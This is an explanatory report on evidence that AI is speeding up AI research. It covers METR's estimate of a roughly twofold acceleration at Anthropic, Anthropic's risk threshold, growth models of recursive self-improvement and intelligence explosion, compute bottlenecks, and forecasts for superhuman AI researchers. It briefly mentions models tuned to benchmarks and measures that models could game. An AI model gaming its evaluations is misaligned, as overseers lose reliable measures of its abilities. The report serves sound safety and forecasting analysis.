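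This pattern suggests that a new training method raised the pace. Progress was fastest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks can supply rewards. The speed-up also came in 2024, when even the best agents had 50% time horizons under an hour, so they can hardly have contributed much to the research. Epoch cautions that "reasoning model" is a loose label, since developers increased reinforcement learning and test-time compute at about the same time.

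If feedback were at work, with better models contributing more to the next ones, progress would keep accelerating rather than speed up once. These two patterns are hard to tell apart early on. Both could fit an index that rises by 10 points in one year and 25 in the next. In the third year, the index would rise by another 25 points after a one-time speedup, but by about 63 if growth were exponential. Epoch's study therefore shows that progress accelerated, but not whether it will keep accelerating.

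### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for a more recent change inside Anthropic, which invited it to review internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

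The data included scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR, a non-profit funded by donations, took no payment for the assessment. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

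METR controlled its conclusions and could state its main findings freely, but Anthropic decided which non-public evidence could appear. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

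### Twice the earlier rate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which METR estimated had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

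The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the trend for all developers the less reliable one.

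METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made it 1.72 times as fast. The same calculation gives only 1.32 times when applied to the estimate for all developers.

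The finding surprised people who study the question. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. The team was therefore unlikely to have been looking for a doubling when it interpreted the data.

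METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

### Training compute and the Mythos jump

METR had seen Anthropic's internal data on training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It rejected this explanation more firmly than any other alternative. Compute still contributed to progress, but steady growth in compute cannot by itself explain a change in pace. Readers cannot check the calculation behind METR's conclusion.

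A single unusually large model could still produce a jump in scores. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored so far above earlier models that the public results alone could be explained by one jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz accepts that reading for public models but says unreleased models rule it out, because they continued the faster trend.

Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year rises by 29. If the pace has doubled, the index should rise by about 29 points again the next year, but if the extra 14 came from a one-time jump, it should rise by only 15.

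A jump combined with a steeper slope also fits METR's graph. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw the graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. When the slope changed ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the ratio was 1.69.

| Data and method | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
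|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

Almost every estimate is above 1, so some acceleration seems likely. The evidence for a doubling is weaker because it depends on treating the whole rise since October 2025 as a change of slope.

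### Unreleased models and the start date

Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so it matters how METR dated them. METR dated both released and unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so dating released models by their release and unreleased ones by their first internal use would have shortened the gap between them and made progress look faster than it was.

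Two of the extra models may add little information. They have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from the public versions' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

The October 2025 start date is also hard to explain by AI assistance. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November and Mythos Preview the following April, and a model can speed up research only after researchers have learned to use it and trained something with its help. METR partly accepts this objection. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that its 80% figure applies to the current pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that these other factors likely played a larger role at the start.

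Dprkay suggests a compromise in which progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. This fits the gradual spread of agents better than a sudden doubling in October 2025 does, but a year of scores is too noisy to confirm it. METR also says the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate, in part because earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

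### Did Anthropic catch up?

A combined trend can accelerate even when no company does, because a fast-growing company overtakes a slower one. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's larger share. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it covers only Anthropic.

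Anthropic could still have sped up because it adopted a method that its competitors already used. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares the companies' separate trends on Epoch's index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. On this reading, Anthropic sped up because of large-scale reasoning training, which took effect there a year later than at OpenAI.

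The published data cannot rule this out. Epoch's two lines suggest that a better training method can make progress permanently faster, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic is compatible with either cause. METR's case for AI as the main cause therefore rests on interviews and internal measures, most of which Anthropic redacted. But two of the 11 interviewed researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

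OpenAI's models offer a way to separate the two causes. OpenAI has already adopted reasoning training, so a second acceleration there in 2026 could not come from adopting it late. OpenAI's report of 18 November includes its own version of the index, OpenAI ECI, which OpenAI classes as a measure of research output, along with lines of code and experiments. Only the index measures what the models can do, so only the index bears on this question. Its rise in 2026 would still have to be compared with OpenAI's pace in 2025, because a comparison with 2023 would count the first acceleration again.

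### Benchmark targeting and saturation

Anthropic could also raise its index by training models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. METR suggested that Anthropic does this less than others, which would be evidence against that explanation, but did not rule it out. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

Saturation makes the recent scores less precise, because one more right answer in a hundred moves the ability estimate further near the top of a test. Under the item-response formula with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, about 18 times as much. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In METR's later study of public models, Kinniment and colleagues also found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving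 rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Dprkay raises another possible bias. Researchers base new benchmarks on what current models can do, and companies then train models in response to those benchmarks. An index built from these tests may therefore tend to form straight lines however fast the underlying progress is. The error bars are also wide enough that the apparent change of pace could be partly noise.

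Naam argues that progress looks slower in work inside companies than on any of these indexes. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. This is a good reason not to assume that a doubling on AECI means a doubling in useful research ability, though it doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns a different company and tidier tasks. Naam also calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the most compelling evidence when it expects AI to double its pace of progress.

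### What a doubling requires of researchers

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger researcher uplift, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three, three times as much as before, for total progress to double from two units to four. If algorithms already accounted for two thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

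Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If a Cobb–Douglas function gives the two equal weight, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of researcher uplift. Making progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast then requires an uplift of about 6 to 9. Cotra allows for a wider range, 4 to 9, and raises the estimate to about 10 because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models.

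These figures are far above the uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 that the company data from earlier in 2026 seemed to support. If Cotra's calculation is run in the other direction, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. An uplift of 1.5 makes overall progress only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

Uplift may have risen a lot between the spring and October, as better internal models came into use. AI may also save computing power, which the calculation leaves out. But staff have overestimated their own gains before, so the self-reported 12 is weak evidence. Unless uplift rose several-fold within months, AI's contribution to the speed-up is probably nearer the bottom of METR's range than the top.

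### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and other coverage repeated this. The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

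METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the private figures, and considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

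The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to growth in compute or other inputs.

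In early November, Anthropic wrote in the S-1 filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could meet the threshold before AI had actually doubled the pace of progress. The filing is therefore compatible with the company's claim in August, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. Whether observed progress alone would meet the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. METR's estimate of about a twofold speedup from all causes would roughly satisfy the first condition if its baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 matches the policy's. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI would fall short if AI had to account for the whole doubling.

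## Will the speed-up feed on itself? Models, limits and forecasts as of late 2026

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Progress may continue at the new pace, or better models may speed up research again, and their successors again after that. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks a twofold speed-up may soon become fourfold and then eightfold. Further doublings are not guaranteed, because they depend on whether each improvement adds research effort faster than the next improvement gets harder to find.

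### When growth accelerates by itself

Software efficiency, *A*, is the ability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, they can train an equally capable model with half the compute. A standard economic model of research gives its growth rate as

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

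Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, and AI doubles every researcher's effort once and then stops getting more useful. Growth immediately becomes 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. But each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29%, so after 1.2 doublings the one-time speed-up is over and growth is back to its original rate. The 1.2 is *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of research effort can produce.

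Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *S* with *A* in the formula, and absorbing the constant of proportion into *c*, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth now accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. The table uses assumed values of 0.5 for *β* and six months for the first doubling. With this *β*, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7% if *λ* is 0.6 and lowers it by about 7% if *λ* is 0.4.

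| *λ* | *r* | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −7% | 11 months | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | +7% | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 2 | +41% | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is close to 1, even that much progress only doubles or halves the pace, so for years it would be hard to tell whether *r* was above or below 1. When *r* is 2, progress speeds up dramatically. In the formula, any *r* above 1 produces infinite growth in a finite time, but real software has limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore assumes that returns worsen and progress slows as software approaches those limits.

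Good's argument that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion takes for granted that *r* is high enough.

### Evidence on the returns to research

Improvements get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Their results imply that steady progress needs ever more research effort, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. Work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025) suggests the same is true of software. In the notation used here, *β* is above zero, so a constant number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress.

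Even if *β* is positive, *r* could be above 1, because AI research effort could grow fast enough to compensate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, interpret Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho as finding this possible, but call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

Past growth gives a simple estimate of *r*. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the gains from rising effort must have just balanced the rising difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3, or exactly 1. That puts AI on the boundary, though the inputs are rough. They also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. With the same growth in effort, *r* would then be 2.1.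 The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from steady growth to explosive acceleration, even before accounting for computing power.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

AI does not yet do all the research, so the condition for today's companies has to include how much a better model actually adds. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, multiply three quantities:

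*r* × (growth in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (growth in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch's index. Multiplying efficiency by *e*, or 2.72, adds about 6.5 points. When *r* is 1, the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

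The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Even if they are right, that is only about 9% per point over the 16 points. Meeting the condition would have required at least a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

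The conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. If *r* is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's own work, which is only one of the inputs to research.

Company spending offers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues cite data suggesting that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. How much this helps the research depends on AI labour's share of it, and a company's spending is a reasonable guide to that share. Even at 30%, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending for one point to add 15%. The share is probably still far below half, but it is rising quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

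A real acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of model training than others. If training uses equal amounts of compute on two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient without improving the other, overall efficiency only almost doubles, as in Amdahl's law. Individual parts can also have limits, so a kernel that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can at most double in speed.

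### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same balance through a reproduction number, much like the *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

The gain *a* measures how strongly an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction *χ* of that gain survives review, testing and integration into the next model. The hardening rate *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, half the gain survives and *σ* is 2, then *R* is 0.75 and the effect of an improvement fades from one development cycle to the next. If nearly all the gain survived, *R* would be almost 1.5, and each improvement would lead to a larger one.

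In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing *R*. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly while its *R* is below 1, and a company whose *R* has just passed 1 may look no different from its rivals. Benchmark trends alone cannot show whether a company's *R* is above 1.

Burtsev simulated several values of *a*, assuming that *χ* rises from one half towards 1 as AI improves and that an improvement takes half a year to benefit research. AGI here means broad competence at economically or scientifically relevant tasks, and ASI means substantially better performance than that.

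| Gain *a* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050 and had no data to estimate *a*, *χ* or *σ*. The pattern across scenarios is more informative. With *a* at 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings ASI forward by 22 years. With *a* at 3, *R* rises slightly above 1 and drops back before AGI, but the lead gained in that period lasts. Feedback can therefore speed up progress a lot without becoming explosive. In every scenario *R* eventually falls below 1, because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit to what current methods can achieve. A new method on the scale of the Transformer could raise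 that limit and start another period of acceleration.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose three companies each have an *R* of 0.8 on their own, and each passes on a further 0.15 to each of the others. The industry then has an *R* of 1.1, although no single company reaches 1. A study of one company, such as METR's of Anthropic, could miss this feedback.

### The compute limit

The simple growth condition assumes that more AI researchers mean proportionally more research. But if a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers and no more computing power, most of them may have to wait for experiments to run.

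Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used the CES function that Kwa applied to code and other work, in which an elasticity above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

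By that test, researchers and compute are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. However, frontier models also grew enormously, and an experiment that was informative for a small model may not be for a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than pay, yet companies had not shifted their spending towards people. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

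The result with an elasticity above 1 implies that progress on fixed hardware can accelerate whenever *r* is above 1. The result with an elasticity below 1 implies that computing power caps useful research effort, so progress would accelerate only if improvements got easier as software advanced, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is a serious problem for the second version. Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but that is a ratio of about nine to one, where Whitfill and Wu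 assumed one to three.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a rule between the two extremes, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Kwa calculated for METR (2026), from Anthropic's code output, that researchers do 2.83 times as much work. If so, software progress becomes 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling labour alone gives 1.46 times the pace, while doubling both labour and chips gives twice the pace. More labour can always speed up progress further, but larger speed-ups take disproportionately more of it. Making progress ten times as fast on the same chips would take 66 times the labour.

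The rule also raises the threshold for accelerating growth. If AI does all the labour on fixed hardware, doubling *A* doubles the labour but multiplies total research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Growth then accelerates only if 0.55 × *λ* exceeds *β*, so *r* has to be above 1.82 instead of 1. In the earlier example with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* now lowers the growth rate by 11% instead of raising it by 7%.

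The main reply is that efficiency gains can also make each AI researcher better. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, doubling training efficiency makes an AI workforce as productive as one with two to four times as many copies. The required *r* is then between 0.9 and 1.9, almost exactly the range the growth data allow. So the compute limit makes a self-feeding acceleration less likely but does not rule one out.

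Historical trends can't separate the effects of the inputs either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots the time horizons of OpenAI's models against the computing power the company used for research and development, and both have grown roughly exponentially. Because they rose together, the record does not show what happens when AI labour grows much faster than computing power.

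The same ambiguity affects the recent acceleration. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Under Greenblatt's rule, if labour and computing power rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli's argument rests on incentives, not on Anthropic's accounts. METR saw internal data and, according to Mowshowitz, observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the details.

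### More chips and larger training runs

In practice, the supply of hardware is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Under Greenblatt's rule, 3.3 times the computing power makes research 1.7 times as fast with no extra labour.

AI also helps to pay for those chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which companies spend on more computing power to build better models still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The economic loop is much slower, though, because companies have to build factories, power plants and data centres. Local opposition can delay it further. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects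 in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that the paper cites.

A slowdown in hardware could also slow software progress. Many algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent: they help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs with 100,000 times the compute four times as efficient. If past gains came partly from moving to larger runs, measurements of past progress overstate what better algorithms could achieve on fixed hardware.

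Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. Training runs do not grow much in a few months, so a company that measures its algorithmic progress every few months will count little of the benefit of scale. This reply depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found mostly large-scale techniques because growing companies needed those, and that they might look for other techniques if hardware were fixed.

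Training also takes time. However much research a company does, an improvement can't contribute to the next round until it is part of a working AI model. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can grow no faster than (ln *R*)/*τ* a year, where *τ* is the length of the development cycle. With a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least six months to double if *R* is 2, and almost two years if *R* is 1.2.

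Companies can shorten the cycle, since software that is twice as efficient can train the same model in half the time, but they then give up the better model that a full-length run would have produced. Changing an agent's scaffold avoids waiting for a training run. The self-improvement loops of 2025 and 2026 did this, but their gains levelled off while the model stayed the same.

### Can AI tell which ideas work?

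AI has advanced fastest where software can check the result, so whether the speed-up feeds on itself depends largely on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a machine that settles many conjectures gives them only part of what they want, while AI companies mostly just want training recipes that work. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields, and replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

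A reader named Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and building the data and environments to go with them. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists some possible measures: a model's loss on unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also notes that advances made for one narrow task often turn out to be general. The Transformer began as a way to translate text, and reasoning training began with mathematics and simple programming problems.

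A study by Patel's team and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in other fields, so the work is easier to automate. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives only a one-time boost, but that AI could keep helping to design new environments for reinforcement learning.

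Patel is right that AI research has more objective measures than most sciences, but checking an idea takes far more computing power than it does in mathematics. A computer can often check a finished proof with little computation, while a training method that works only at scale has to be tested in a large run. Better judgment about which ideas to test would save some of that computing power, but judgment was still the weakest research skill of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026.

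The measures also favour some abilities over others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. A narrow system might then discover something that removes this limitation, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

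### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts some of the earliest dates. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

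METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending current trends:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported researcher uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of work at each of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
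| Extend the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Fit their full model to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI | February 2027 |

Most of these dates don't require progress to accelerate further. Only the full model includes the effect of automation on later research. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several use Anthropic's figures and the last depends on METR's estimate of AI's contribution. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, as the trend for all developers suggests, the full model would give a later date.

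The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, an estimate the group later raised to about 75%. The group now estimates that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such large revisions show that the group responds to evidence, but also that its models have not predicted that evidence well.

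Patel expects slightly slower progress, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, though OpenAI met its September 2026 goal by its own measures. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress, but they also see internal results that others don't.

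Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the lead author of the 2024 study of research returns, expects full automation much later, with a median forecast of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only acceleration in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In such an acceleration, AI would improve itself many times over with fixed computing power and little new outside data. Erdil argues that the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in a feedback loop that runs through many orders of magnitude. Erdil still expects AI to keep improving, and predicts that by the end of 2027 it will beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

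Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the possibility that even AGI's effects, though profound, will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt. AI's small effect on most businesses so far gives this view some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three.

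Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider both rapid acceleration and slow progress possible. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more investment and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They expect any self-feeding growth to level off eventually, but say nobody knows when.

Expectations have shifted since August 2025, when METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten forecasters with outstanding tournament records how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would triple for at least two years before 2029. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the tournament forecasters. The groups were small, and the question measured progress in effective compute, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the November 2026 forecasts.

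### The assumptions that divide the forecasters

The gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2040 comes largely from disagreement about computing power. Kokotajlo expects that once AI automates the research, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and current limitations, such as how much data models need, will then disappear quickly. Erdil thinks fixed computing power and data may halt the process much earlier. For Kokotajlo to be right, *r* in the growth condition must stay high enough to overcome the compute limit through many doublings. The available estimates are consistent with this but don't strongly support it.

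Forecasters also disagree about how much AI is speeding up research now. Lifland and colleagues start from a 1.7-fold speed-up. If much of that came from extra computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests, or from Anthropic adopting reasoning training late, their starting point is too high. A date in 2027 could still be right, because some of their methods extend recent trends whatever caused them. But there would be less reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

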